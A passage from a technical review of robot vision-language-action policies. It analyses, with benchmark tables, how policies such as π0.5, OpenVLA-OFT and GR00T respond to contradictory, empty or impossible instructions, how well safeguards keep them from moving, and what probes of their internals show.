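| False attribute for the destination | 84.4 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
| Both | 88.2 | 94.2 | 98.4 |
| Impossible position | 76.4 | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| None | 3.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the intended task 97.8% of the time when the instruction gave a false attribute for the object. A policy without usable text could reach at most 10%, so OpenVLA-OFT must have ignored the adjective and used the rest of the instruction to select the task. In training, it never needed a colour word to tell any two of the ten tasks apart, so the loss did not penalize ignoring one.

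OpenVLA-OFT scores as well on LIBERO-Object with no instruction as with the right one, so this benchmark cannot show whether the model uses language. The comparison is more informative for π0, which completed 26.8% of LIBERO-Object tasks without an instruction and between 90.2% and 98.2% with a contradictory one. Evidently, a sentence that resembles the familiar instruction is enough to trigger the familiar behaviour, even if one word in it is wrong.

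Whether completing the original task counts as a failure also depends on how the instruction was edited. A person who asks for the white bowl when all the bowls are black may have misremembered the colour and be happy with a black one, or may want a bowl that is in another room. A helpful human assistant would probably ask. Someone who says "under the cabinet" is less likely to be satisfied with a bottle on top of it, so instructions that name impossible positions are the better test. In LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 still put the object in its usual place in 93.6% of attempts with those instructions.

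A confused policy can also score well on ICBench. Zhang and colleagues measure language use as the success rate with normal instructions minus the success rate with contradictory ones. A policy would get a large difference if it noticed the contradiction and stopped, but also if it got confused and dropped the bottle. π0 has the largest difference in the benchmark, 19.4 points for impossible positions in LIBERO-Goal, which the researchers take as a sign of slightly stronger language use. But π0 also breaks down most when its instruction is missing, so at least some of those 19.4 points may come from confusion.

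They saw the same behaviour on a physical arm. π0 had learned to put a blue cube into an open drawer, and it frequently still did so when the instruction named a property the cube lacked or an impossible position. They give no counts for these trials, so the demonstration shows that the behaviour occurs outside simulation but not how often.

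## What do policies do when the instruction names no task they can carry out?

A deployed robot will sometimes get an instruction it cannot act on. The speech recogniser may drop a command or pick up a remark from a nearby conversation, or someone may ask for an object that is not there. The robot should then stay where it is. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues, tests whether policies do this.

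They ran six checkpoints on LIBERO-Goal, each from the same 200 starting states, and changed only the instruction text. Some inputs described no task, such as an empty string, "do something", "xxx" or "the coffee is hot". Others named a task, but the object was absent ("open the refrigerator door") or the action was impossible for the robot ("eat the cream cheese"). They sorted the episodes into the four categories described earlier, from completing a task to never starting one.

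No checkpoint held still in any of the 3,600 episodes where the instruction was the empty string, "do something" or "xxx". The table shows the results for the empty string, in percent of 200 episodes. "Usual score" counts only success at the task for which LIBERO made the starting state.

| Checkpoint | Usual score, normal instruction | Usual score, no instruction | Completed any task, no instruction | Most frequent task, no instruction |
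|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 9.0 | 94.0 | Bowl on the plate (119 episodes) |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 92.5 | 6.5 | 63.0 | Wine bottle on the rack (52) |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 5.0 | 56.5 | Bowl on the plate (70) |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 3.0 | 43.5 | Bowl on top of the cabinet (45) |
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 2.5 | 30.5 | Bowl on the plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | Turn on the stove (5) |

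Five of the six policies completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, though they scored between 2.5% and 9.0% on the usual measure. The gap was widest for π0.5, which still finished tasks almost as often as with normal instructions.

Because blank-instruction scores on LIBERO-Goal have a ceiling of 10%, multiplying a published score by ten estimates how often the robot completed any of the suite's tasks.

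SmolVLA is the exception. It moved in every episode but rarely completed anything. With no instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes but turned it on in only five, so it may have a default task that it usually fails to finish. It also scored lowest with normal instructions, so Jang and colleagues could not tell whether it had selected no task or was just less skilled.

### Where the default task comes from

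All six checkpoints saw the same scenes but had different default tasks, so the scene alone does not determine the default. Training data may explain part of the difference. The documentation for π0.5 and Evo-1 lists all four LIBERO suites as training data, and FastWAM's original training setup used them too. In one of those suites, LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, which is the default for these three checkpoints. NVIDIA's GR00T checkpoint trained on LIBERO-Goal alone and most often put the bowl on the cabinet. Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT, also trained on LIBERO-Goal alone, turned on the stove or put the bowl on it. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing how often each task appears in training.

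A default is also only a tendency. When Jang and colleagues reran the GR00T checkpoints without an instruction and changed only the random numbers the policy uses to generate its movements, the same starting state gave the same outcome only 47% to 65% of the time. They report that each checkpoint's most frequent task was the same for all three inputs. Evo-1 is a marginal exception, because with "do something" it put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times.

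Each checkpoint completed about as many tasks with an empty string or "xxx" as with "do something", so it matters little here whether a robot that puts the bowl on the plate has complied with "do something". It arguably has, because the instruction asks for action, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes requests that leave the intended object or location open among those that robots should decline. Some software also replaces an empty instruction with a request, such as "Perform the task." in the GR00T N1.7 policy in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library.

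Every policy moved, which is less surprising given that no demonstration shows a robot without a task and some developers delete the frames in which the robot stands still. In the factorisation from the first section, P(action | image) is therefore close to zero for staying still at the start of an episode. The text factor multiplies this probability, so staying still remains unlikely even when the text strongly favours it.

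### Requests that have the form of a task

Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints six impossible requests, including "paint the cabinet red" and "throw the bowl at the wall". Neither checkpoint held still in any episode. The researchers' checkpoint completed one of the scene's tasks in 61.0% of episodes, and NVIDIA's did so in 73.0%. When the researchers' checkpoint received requests for absent objects, it completed a task in 63.5% of episodes.

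NVIDIA's version finished a task in only 43.5% of episodes with no instruction, so it was more likely to finish something after an impossible request than after none. Words such as "bowl" and "cream cheese" in the requests may have steered it toward a task it knew. The completion rate doesn't show which task the robot did after each request, so putting the cheese in the bowl in response to "eat the cream cheese" counts the same as turning on the stove, though a user would probably find the first mistake easier to understand.

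*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies across all four LIBERO suites. Its 1,413 instructions contradict themselves, name something absent, assume a false spatial relation or ask for something physically impossible. Each policy tried every instruction from five starting states. The policies still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of episodes. OpenVLA had the lowest rate, compared with 78.7% when the instruction was valid, and π0.5 had the highest, compared with 94.5%. Averaged over the eight policies, the rate was 69.9% for self-contradictory instructions, 64.3% for absent objects, 51% for false spatial relations and 47% for physical impossibilities.

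To distinguish robots that stopped from robots that tried and failed, Hou and colleagues looked at failures in which the same policy, from the same starting state, had succeeded with the valid instruction. In these failures, the gripper closed on average 59% to 74% as much distance to the original object as it had in the successful run, depending on the policy. The size of the policies' movements fell by only 13% to 37%. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence".

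The approach figure may overstate how often the robot was still pursuing the original object, because on a small table a gripper that moves toward almost any object also gets closer to the others. The movement figure does not have this problem, and it would have fallen much more if the robot had stopped. Hou and colleagues also stress that the failures varied widely, so in some of them the robot may have departed from the task.

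An evaluator can also make a request impossible by changing the scene instead of the text. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO-Object scene but kept the instruction to pick it up. The arm still made its grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. They don't report how often this happened, but the motion suggests that the policy did not check whether the object was there.

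### Does the text choose the task but not whether to act?

Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T checkpoints feasible instructions for other tasks in the same scene. The researchers' checkpoint did the specified task in 92.0% of episodes and NVIDIA's in 96.0%, almost the same as their success rates with the usual instructions. With no instruction, the checkpoints did the same tasks from the same starting states in only 3.0% and 5.0% of episodes. The researchers conclude that the instruction determines which task the robot does, but not whether it starts.

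The swap results establish the first half of this conclusion for one kitchen layout and two checkpoints that share an architecture. Xie and Alanwar's tests extend it to two more policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which each completed the swapped task in 97% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. It does not extend to other layouts, because a GR00T N1.7 policy almost never followed a swapped instruction in LIBERO-Object scenes.

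The evidence that text does not stop policies from starting to move is broader. All six checkpoints moved in every episode without an instruction, and Hou and colleagues saw only modest reductions in movement across eight policies. Jang and colleagues go further and write that the scene determines whether a task is executed at all. But they tested only one scene layout, so they could not observe the effect of changing it. Their results also show that text affects whether the robot completes a task, since FastWAM did so in 95.5% of episodes with a normal instruction and 30.5% with none. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that none of the wordings they tried kept these policies from moving.

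### Four ways to keep the robot from starting

The simplest safeguard is software that blocks all movement until a command arrives. Jang and colleagues calculated its effect from episodes they had already recorded. For π0.5, it would have prevented 188 unintended completions with the empty string, but not the 180 with "do something" or the 173 with "xxx". It would also let through every impossible request, so it is enough only if someone checks each command before the robot receives it.

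They then tried three methods that could in principle respond to what the text contains:

- Prefix: put "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction.
- Gate: compare the movement planned for the given instruction with the movement planned for an empty one, and hold the arm still if they are nearly the same.
- Fine-tuning: train the policy to hold still when the text describes no task.

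The table shows how the prefix and the gate affected the usual score with normal instructions, and how often the gate kept the robot still when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". All figures are percentages.

| Checkpoint | Score, no safeguard | Score, prefix | Score, gate | Held still by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 66.0–100 |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 98.5–100 |
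| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 100 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 99.0–100 |
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 | 96.0–100 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 100 |

The prefix never kept a robot still. It raised the number of unintended completions for three checkpoints, and SmolVLA almost stopped following its normal instructions. Jang and colleagues think that the policies treated the prefix as part of the task description. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but Hou and colleagues got a similar result when they told policies to check whether a request made sense. For OpenVLA, this warning reduced completion of the original task more when the request was valid (20.2 points) than when it was invalid (5.4 points).

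Negation may be part of the difficulty. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested π0.5 on instructions that exclude something, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". It succeeded in 2.60% of attempts after training only on positive instructions, and in 88.45% after they added and trained a few layers to handle negation. Their method adapts the policy to a chosen set of negated instructions, so the results do not show that the adapted policy could obey "do not move".

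**The gate.** The gate acts once, at the start of the episode. The policy plans a short stretch of movement for the given text (a) and another for an empty string (b), using the same image and the same random numbers. The gate then computes the distance between them:

d = (1/H) Σₖ √( Σⱼ ((aₖⱼ − bₖⱼ) / σⱼ)² )

Here k runs over the H steps of the plan, j runs over the dimensions of the movement, and σⱼ is the usual spread of dimension j. To set a threshold, Jang and colleagues had each policy plan repeatedly for the same instruction with different random numbers, and chose the value that 95% of the distances fell below. If d is above the threshold, the robot proceeds. For their version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.179, and the median distance was 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for real instructions.

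The gate worked well for five checkpoints, wrongly stopping at most 5% of normal instructions. For π0.5, it stopped 22.0% of them and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes. Most of the wrongly stopped instructions were for three tasks, including π0.5's default. This suggests a weakness in the design. If a policy would put the bowl on the plate anyway, asking it to do so may hardly change its plan, so the gate cannot tell that request from no instruction. By the same logic, though nobody has tested this, the gate could stop nearly every valid request in a scene where the policy ignores its instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT does in LIBERO-Object.

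The gate also has to act early. On the first image, only 11.1% of the pairs of plans that the researchers' GR00T version made for two different instructions were closer together than the threshold. By step 75, the share was 94.6%, because by then the image largely showed which task was under way.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, three times with different random seeds. In 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and replaced the recorded movement with no movement. In 1,800 episodes with an empty string, "do something" or "xxx" as the instruction, none of the three policies completed a task, and they touched nothing in at least 98% of episodes. With normal instructions, they still scored between 91.5% and 95.0%.

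The policies did not always pass the stricter test of keeping the arm within 5 cm. Depending on the input, the first policy passed in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, the second in 1.0% to 57.0% and the third in 25.0% to 81.0%. The arm drifted slowly, and the second policy's median drift was between 4.8 and 8.1 cm, so its pass rate depends heavily on the choice of a 5 cm limit. A drift of 8 cm could still matter to someone standing nearby, but it is a much smaller problem than picking up a bottle.

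The policies failed more seriously when the instruction named an absent object. All three moved in every one of those episodes and completed a task in 66% to 70% of them, slightly more than the 63.5% for the version without this training. They had learned to hold still when the text doesn't resemble a task, but not when the scene makes the task impossible.

Jang and colleagues write that none of their methods stops the robot from starting on an infeasible task. They tested infeasible tasks only with fine-tuning, and ran the gate and the prefix only on normal, empty, neutral and nonsense text. The gate would probably not stop the robot either, because it checks whether the text changes the plan, and an infeasible instruction such as "open the refrigerator door" may well change it.

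### Stopping partway, and judging the request first

A user may also withdraw a request after the robot has begun. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policy start a task, then handed control to a version trained never to do that task. Some of these versions did not turn on the stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in nearly every episode when they took over partway. Others left a task unfinished by dropping the bottle the robot was holding.

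Liu and colleagues instead trained the policy to freeze and leave its gripper unchanged at every point in demonstrations of the forbidden task. After a handover, completion of the forbidden task fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and they recorded no drops. The policy still succeeded at 96.9% of its other tasks in LIBERO-Spatial and 93.1% in LIBERO-Object. They tested one type of policy with one training seed, in simulation, and only on tasks where freezing was safe. The method also needs demonstrations of each forbidden task, so it does not teach a policy to recognise impossible requests it has never seen.

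A separate model can also judge the request before the robot moves. *RationalVLA* (2025) describes a system in which a high-level model can reject defective instructions and a low-level policy controls the arm. Unlike a filter that reads only the text, such a judge can use the camera image to check whether there is a refrigerator to open. But it can be wrong. Jang and colleagues cite *The Yes-Man Syndrome* as evidence that planners built on vision-language models accept ambiguous instructions and false premises, although a warning in the prompt made those planners decline more often.

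## Why does the same policy obey in one scene and ignore the instruction in another?

OpenVLA-OFT nearly always switches tasks when someone changes the instruction in LIBERO-Goal scenes, but almost never does in LIBERO-Object scenes. Xie and Alanwar got both results from a single set of weights, so whether the policy follows instructions depends on the scene. They propose that a policy relies on the instruction to the extent that, in training, the instruction provided information that the scene did not. The difference between the LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object results supports this, but the experiment they ran to confirm it failed. Later tests with moved objects suggest that a policy can obey a changed instruction without looking for the object it names.

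### The cue-conflict experiment

The method comes from the psychology of perception, where experimenters give a person two cues to the same fact, make them disagree, and see which one the person's answer matches. Here the cues are the scene and the instruction. The robot starts from a scene's usual starting state but is given a swapped instruction, and the first task it completes counts as its choice.

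Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. Each of the ten LIBERO-Goal scenes allows nine instruction swaps, which gives 450 episodes per wording at five starting states per swap. Each LIBERO-Object scene allows five swaps. LIBERO-Spatial allows none because its ten tasks share one goal, so they could only degrade the correct instruction.

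They gave each swapped instruction in six forms. The table shows how often, in percent, the robot completed the instructed task on LIBERO-Goal.

| Form of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of the words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| Random letters, or an empty string | 10–13 | 7–12 |

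Content words are enough to tell the ten tasks apart, since "bowl plate" and "bowl stove" still differ. OpenVLA-OFT's drop from 97% to 74% therefore comes from the unfamiliar form of the text rather than missing information. Deleting words at random sometimes removes information needed to identify the task. For example, "put the bowl on the" fits three of the ten tasks, so no policy could score 97% on that row.

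The 10% to 13% in the last row comes from the robot doing its default task, which matches the swapped instruction in 9 of the 90 combinations of scene and swap.

On LIBERO-Object, the wording made no difference to OpenVLA-OFT. At every level, including the original sentence naming another visible object, it completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of swapped episodes and the scene's own task in 97% to 100%. The next table compares the suites, in percent. The "Unreadable" columns give success at the scene's own task when the instruction was random letters or an empty string.

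| Policy | Goal, swapped: did the instructed task | Object, swapped: did the instructed task | Object, unreadable | Spatial, unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy per suite | 97 | 0–1 | 97–100 | 61–64 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | 98 | 0 | 100 | 82–86 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 28 | 62–72 | 76–79 |

The middle row matters most because it covers a single network, which learned to use the instruction on the Goal table and ignore it on the Object tables. The difference therefore can't come from separate training runs that produced an obedient policy and a disobedient one. The network's scores with unreadable text are also close to those that Fang and colleagues measured for a jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction.

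π0.5 behaved differently on LIBERO-Object. With a swapped instruction it did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The split was the same in every scene, so a few difficult layouts don't explain it. The π0.5 in *Encoded but Not in Control* completed such requests less than half as often and did the original task more than twice as often. Xie and Alanwar used a version distributed with LeRobot, and the fine-tuning behind that version may account for the gap.

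### What the instruction adds to the scene

The entropy argument from the first section predicts the main contrast, because the instruction adds information only on LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar observe that the weight a policy puts on the instruction follows the same order.

But the information account only explains why a policy has to use the instruction where the task depends on it, not what the policy will do where the instruction is redundant, and the results there vary a good deal. OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction completely on Object. On Spatial, where the instruction adds equally little, the single-suite version loses more than a third of its success without it, because it still succeeds on some tasks but fails completely on others. π0.5 behaves similarly on both suites and relies somewhat on the instruction in each.

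The comparison is also a correlation across three suites, as Xie and Alanwar acknowledge, and the suites differ in more than information. LIBERO-Goal's tasks call for different movements, such as opening a drawer, turning a knob or pushing a plate, while LIBERO-Object's ten tasks share one movement and name different objects. A network might more easily learn to connect text with large differences in movement than with small ones, and a comparison of three suites can't distinguish that explanation from the information account.

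Another possibility is that networks simply cannot balance two sources. People can. If a judgment from the image alone has error variance σᵥ², and one from the text alone has σₜ², the best weight to put on the image is

w = σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²)

Under this rule, a vague sentence gets less weight than a precise one, but still gets some. Xie and Alanwar asked six vision-language models to locate a marker from a picture and a sentence, and varied the sharpness of the picture and the precision of the sentence. All six models shifted weight between the two in the direction the rule prescribes, but with only 11% to 82% of the ideal slope, and between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence. So networks related to the ones inside robot policies can respond to the quality of a cue. OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, ignores a clear instruction on LIBERO-Object.

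### The coloured square

To test for cause rather than correlation, Xie and Alanwar tried to make the instruction redundant in a suite where policies need it. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model, already trained on other robot data with instructions, in two separate runs on LIBERO-Goal. In one run, they added a coloured square to a corner of every training image from the outside camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The other run had no square. The square identifies the task in every frame, just as the layout does in LIBERO-Object. If predictability alone determined which cue a policy uses, the policy trained with the square should have stopped following the instruction.

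The policy trained with squares showed little sign of using them. When the square indicated the scene's own task and the instruction named another, this policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable and the square was the only usable cue, it completed the task indicated by the square in 7% to 8% of episodes, against 3% to 6% for the other policy. Removing the square at test time or making it match the instruction changed no result by more than five percentage points, which is about the margin of error.

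Xie and Alanwar conclude that a model can fail to learn a cue that fully specifies the task if another pathway already fits the data. The base model could already turn instructions into movements, so the error was small by the time the square could have been useful. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, while children who cannot yet read are unaffected.

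A small invented example shows why a head start can settle the matter. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network adds up a contribution from the text, wₜ, and one from the square, wₛ. The loss is

L = ½ (1 − wₜ − wₛ)²

The derivative with respect to either weight is −(1 − wₜ − wₛ), so each training step raises both by the same amount, and learning stops when they add up to 1. If the text's weight starts at 0.9 and the square's at 0, they end at 0.95 and 0.05. If the text and the square later disagree, the text counts 19 times as much. If both weights start at 0, each ends at 0.5, and the text and the square count equally when they disagree. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows how the same data can lead to different policies depending on where training begins.

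On this account, policies rely on the layout in LIBERO-Object because the vision part of the network already represents the arrangement of objects well. But Xie and Alanwar did not measure this advantage separately from the outcome, so the account could explain whichever cue a policy ends up using. It also requires the same base model to favour the text in one suite and the layout in another.

The experiment also lacks a control, trained with the square and no text, to show whether the policy could learn the square at all. If that control also scored about 10%, the failure would have little to do with competition from the instruction. This is plausible because the square, a patch in the corner, was a much smaller signal than an arrangement of bottles and boxes. It covered 1/64 of one camera's image and never appeared in the wrist camera's view. The fine-tuning also adjusted only a small set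 of added parameters for 15,005 steps.

The failed test is evidence against the claim that a policy ignores its instruction whenever the image predicts the task. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that policies use the instruction when they cannot succeed without it. The head-start explanation is plausible but untested.

### Does obeying a swap show understanding?

A policy only has to tell ten sentences apart to obey a swapped instruction on LIBERO-Goal. It could treat each sentence as a label for one of ten movements it has learned. Similarly, TurboVLA did almost as well on LIBERO with learned task codes as with English instructions.

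The wording results don't settle whether OpenVLA-OFT uses the instruction only as a label. A policy that matched each instruction to the closest of ten known sentences would also cope with paraphrases and do worse with words missing. When Xie and Alanwar heavily blurred both camera images but kept the full sentence, completion of the instructed task on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97% to 11%. The policy therefore needs to see to carry out the movement, though the strange images may also have confused it. It remains possible that the text selects a familiar movement towards a familiar place and vision only helps with the details.

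An evaluator can test this by changing something a label cannot capture. For example, they can move the named object away from its familiar place, or make a new request from words and movements the policy already knows.

### Going where the object used to be

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded. In one condition they kept the instruction and swapped the requested object with another one on the table. In the other they kept the scene and asked for a different object in it, choosing scenes where that object's current location, its location in training and the location of the scene's usual target were all different. A robot that follows the scene goes to the usual target, one that treats the instruction as a label for a place goes to where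 the requested object stood in training, and one that finds the named object goes to its current location.

The table counts first closes. The last two columns are from the condition with the exchanged object.

| Policy | Episodes per condition | New request: place of usual target | New request: old place of requested object | New request: requested object | Object moved: its old place | Object moved: the object itself |
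|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 199 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 121 | 42 |

When the policies received a new request, the gripper closed on the named object in two of 1,000 episodes. The policies failed for opposite reasons. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly went to the scene's usual target, which is the vision shortcut described earlier. The three π policies went to the spot where the requested object had stood during training, although a different object now stood there. Zhang and colleagues call this the instruction shortcut.

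In the five scenes here, changing the instruction changed π0's destination in essentially every episode. The words affected where it went, but they sent it to the wrong object. π0 also completed none of the requests for other objects in Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-Object scenes, and that score does not necessarily mean it ignored the instruction.

The two shortcuts are easy to confuse in LIBERO-Object because each of the ten tasks puts its target in one of only two positions. When a robot goes to the requested object's training position, it picks up the scene's usual target if the two objects shared that position in training, and the simulator records that it did the training task. If they had different positions, it picks up some third object. In Xie and Alanwar's test, π0.5 did the scene's own task in 30% of episodes and neither that task nor the requested one in 42%. These results may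 include both cases, but nobody has sorted the episodes.

The results in *Encoded but Not in Control* do not fit this explanation well. In its tests, π0.5 went for either the original or the requested object in 99.5% of trials, so it went for a third object in at most 0.5%. The five combinations of scene and request in the table should be among the 50 that the paper tested. If π0.5 had behaved in those five as it did for Zhang and colleagues, those five alone would have produced a third-object choice in about 8% of all trials. The two groups probably tested different versions of π0.5, so the instruction shortcut may not exist in every version.

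All six policies had trained on LIBERO-Object demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't explain why three followed the scene and three followed the instruction. In those demonstrations, either the layout or the instruction is enough to determine where the gripper should go. Xie and Alanwar expect a head start to decide which of the two a policy follows in this situation, and the split between policies fits that. Having a large language model isn't enough to give the instruction that head start, because OpenVLA-OFT has the largest of the six and followed the scene every time.

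Policies do use the instruction in LIBERO-Goal, so it allows a more direct check on what following an instruction means. Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to six new positions each, left the old positions empty, and ran ten episodes per position with familiar instructions. At the training positions, OpenVLA-OFT's gripper first closed on the right object in 30 of 30 episodes. At the new positions it did so in 3 of 180. This version of the policy was trained on several suites together, like the one that followed 98% of swapped instructions on the same table in Xie and Alanwar's test. The instruction evidently selected something closer to a place to reach for than an object.

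The information argument predicts this too, with the roles of instruction and image reversed. The bowl stands in nearly the same place in every LIBERO-Goal demonstration, so once the policy has read "bowl" it gains almost nothing by finding the bowl in the image. Zhang and colleagues note that remembering where an object usually is and locating it lead to the same reach in training, so training does little to favor either.

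Missing skill could explain some of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, since it had not been shown how to reach for a bowl in those spots. π0.5, which had broader earlier training, did much better. It closed on the moved object in all 40 episodes where the object had moved less than 20 cm, 22 of 40 at 20 to 30 cm, and 24 of 100 beyond that. It can therefore often find a named object near its old place, but the farther the object has moved, the more often the policy goes to the old place instead.

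### Does the instruction override what the robot sees?

An arm going to the wrong place is not enough to show that an instruction can override vision, because the policy might have failed to recognise the moved object. Zhang and colleagues tested this inside π0.5, where the words reach the part of the network that plans the movement by two routes. That part receives the words directly, and it also receives the image after the words have influenced how the network represents it. The researchers blocked each route in turn and left the image and the instruction unchanged.

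When the object was swapped with another and neither route was blocked, the gripper closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. (The table gives 42 because it includes tasks in which the object had moved to another target's usual position.) Blocking the route through the image reduced the count from 29 to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was therefore already using the image to look for the named object, but the direct effect of the words steered it toward the old position. In the original scenes, where the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made no real difference, and 199 of 200 reaches succeeded.

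They then blocked the route through the image and varied the text on the direct route. In the alphabet-soup scene, the gripper closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes when the direct route carried the soup instruction, and in none when it carried no text. In the orange-juice scene, an instruction naming another object sent the gripper to that object's old place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when there was no text. In each scene, only one of the two instructions they tried consistently drew the gripper to the named object's old place.

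This is good evidence for an instruction shortcut in π0.5. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two routes aren't fully separate, because the representations of the words already contain information from the image before the direct route uses them. In π0, blocking the direct route never led the gripper to the moved object, so that policy may fail because it can't find the object. The evidence for both policies comes from one simulated arm and five tasks.

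### New requests made of old parts

A label-reader should also fail on a new sentence, even if all its parts are familiar. LIBERO-PRO includes such requests for the LIBERO-Goal table, and Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 9.4% of episodes over ten requests. Nearly all the successes were on "turn off the stove", which differs from a training instruction by one word. On the other nine requests, it succeeded once in 450 episodes. Its gripper went to the right object first fairly often, for instance in 70% of episodes for "put the wine bottle in the bowl", but the policy almost never went on to do what the instruction asked.

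π0.5 succeeded in 23.4% overall. It put the wine bottle on the plate in 31 of 50 episodes, though the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations only ever show the bottle going to the cabinet or the rack. A policy that picked one of ten memorised movements could not have done this, so π0.5 must respond to "wine bottle" and "plate" separately at least some of the time. The same policy picked up the cream cheese every time when told to put it on the rack and never got it there.

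## Is the instruction lost inside the network, or present but unused?

When a user asks for the milk and the robot takes the ketchup, the network may have lost the word "milk", or it may still hold the word without using it to choose the target. The robot's behavior alone doesn't show which happened, so several groups have examined the networks' internals. They find that the instruction is still present inside them. On LIBERO-Goal, the policies also act on it, although some of the internal measurements seem to suggest otherwise.

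Most of these policies are transformers. A transformer splits images into patches and text into tokens (words or parts of words), and represents each patch or token as a list of numbers called activations. In each of its layers, it updates these activations using attention, which lets one patch or token draw information from others. In π0.5, the action expert draws information from the image patches and text tokens.

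Reading a network's activations shows what information is present, but later steps may not use that information. To find out what controls the robot, researchers have to change something, such as the activations, and watch what the robot does.

### Reading out the requested object

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations, while leaving the network itself unchanged. *Encoded but Not in Control* describes probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two of the policies that kept reaching for the original object when the instruction named another. The researchers paired each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes with a request for each of its six objects, which gave 60 combinations, and collected another 36 from their physical robot. They averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens and, for each layer, solved

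min ‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here X holds the activations, Y marks the correct label for each example, the probe learns W and b, and λ keeps the weights small. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on robot data. They identified the scene nearly as well. The paper plots these accuracies and calls them near-ceiling but gives no exact figures.

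To pass the object test, the probe only has to recognise one of ten sentences. It reads activations at the positions of the words themselves, and each LIBERO-Object sentence occurs in six different scenes, so a held-out example will usually repeat a sentence from the probe's training set. A common safeguard is a control task, where the experimenter gives each sentence an arbitrary label and checks whether the same probe learns those labels too, but the paper describes no such control. Its result shows that fine-tuning did not erase the word "milk", but not that the network had connected the word with the carton on the table.

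In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on five VLA policies. In the late layers, the probes told types of prompt apart with over 99% accuracy, but this too is an easy test, since some of the prompts were empty. Their behavioural tests give a better example of information that is present but unused. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

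### Reading out the planned movement

A policy normally converts the activations of its last layer into a movement. A layerwise action lens applies that same conversion after earlier layers, to estimate what movement the network is heading towards at that point. For *Encoded but Not in Control*, the researchers recorded one successful LIBERO-Object episode per model. Each time the policy planned a movement, they reran the planning with a different text but the same images, robot state and random numbers. They then computed the mean squared difference from the original plan:

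D = (1/HC) Σₕ Σ꜀ (âₕ꜀ − âₕ꜀,original)²

The sum runs over the H time steps of the plan and its C = 7 movement coordinates. In all four models, naming an object absent from the scene generally changed the plan least, naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most.

The text therefore reaches the layers that produce movement. But D does not measure the direction of a change, so it cannot show whether the plan shifted towards the milk or merely became less accurate. The differences also tended to grow as the movement was refined, partly because each refinement starts from the result of the previous one. With one episode per model, the ordering is suggestive at best.

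### How much the movement draws on the words

Attention analysis measures how much each input position contributes to the movement. For an input position j, the researchers added up everything the action expert drew from it across all layers, as a vector eⱼ, and calculated its share:

sⱼ = ‖eⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖eₖ‖

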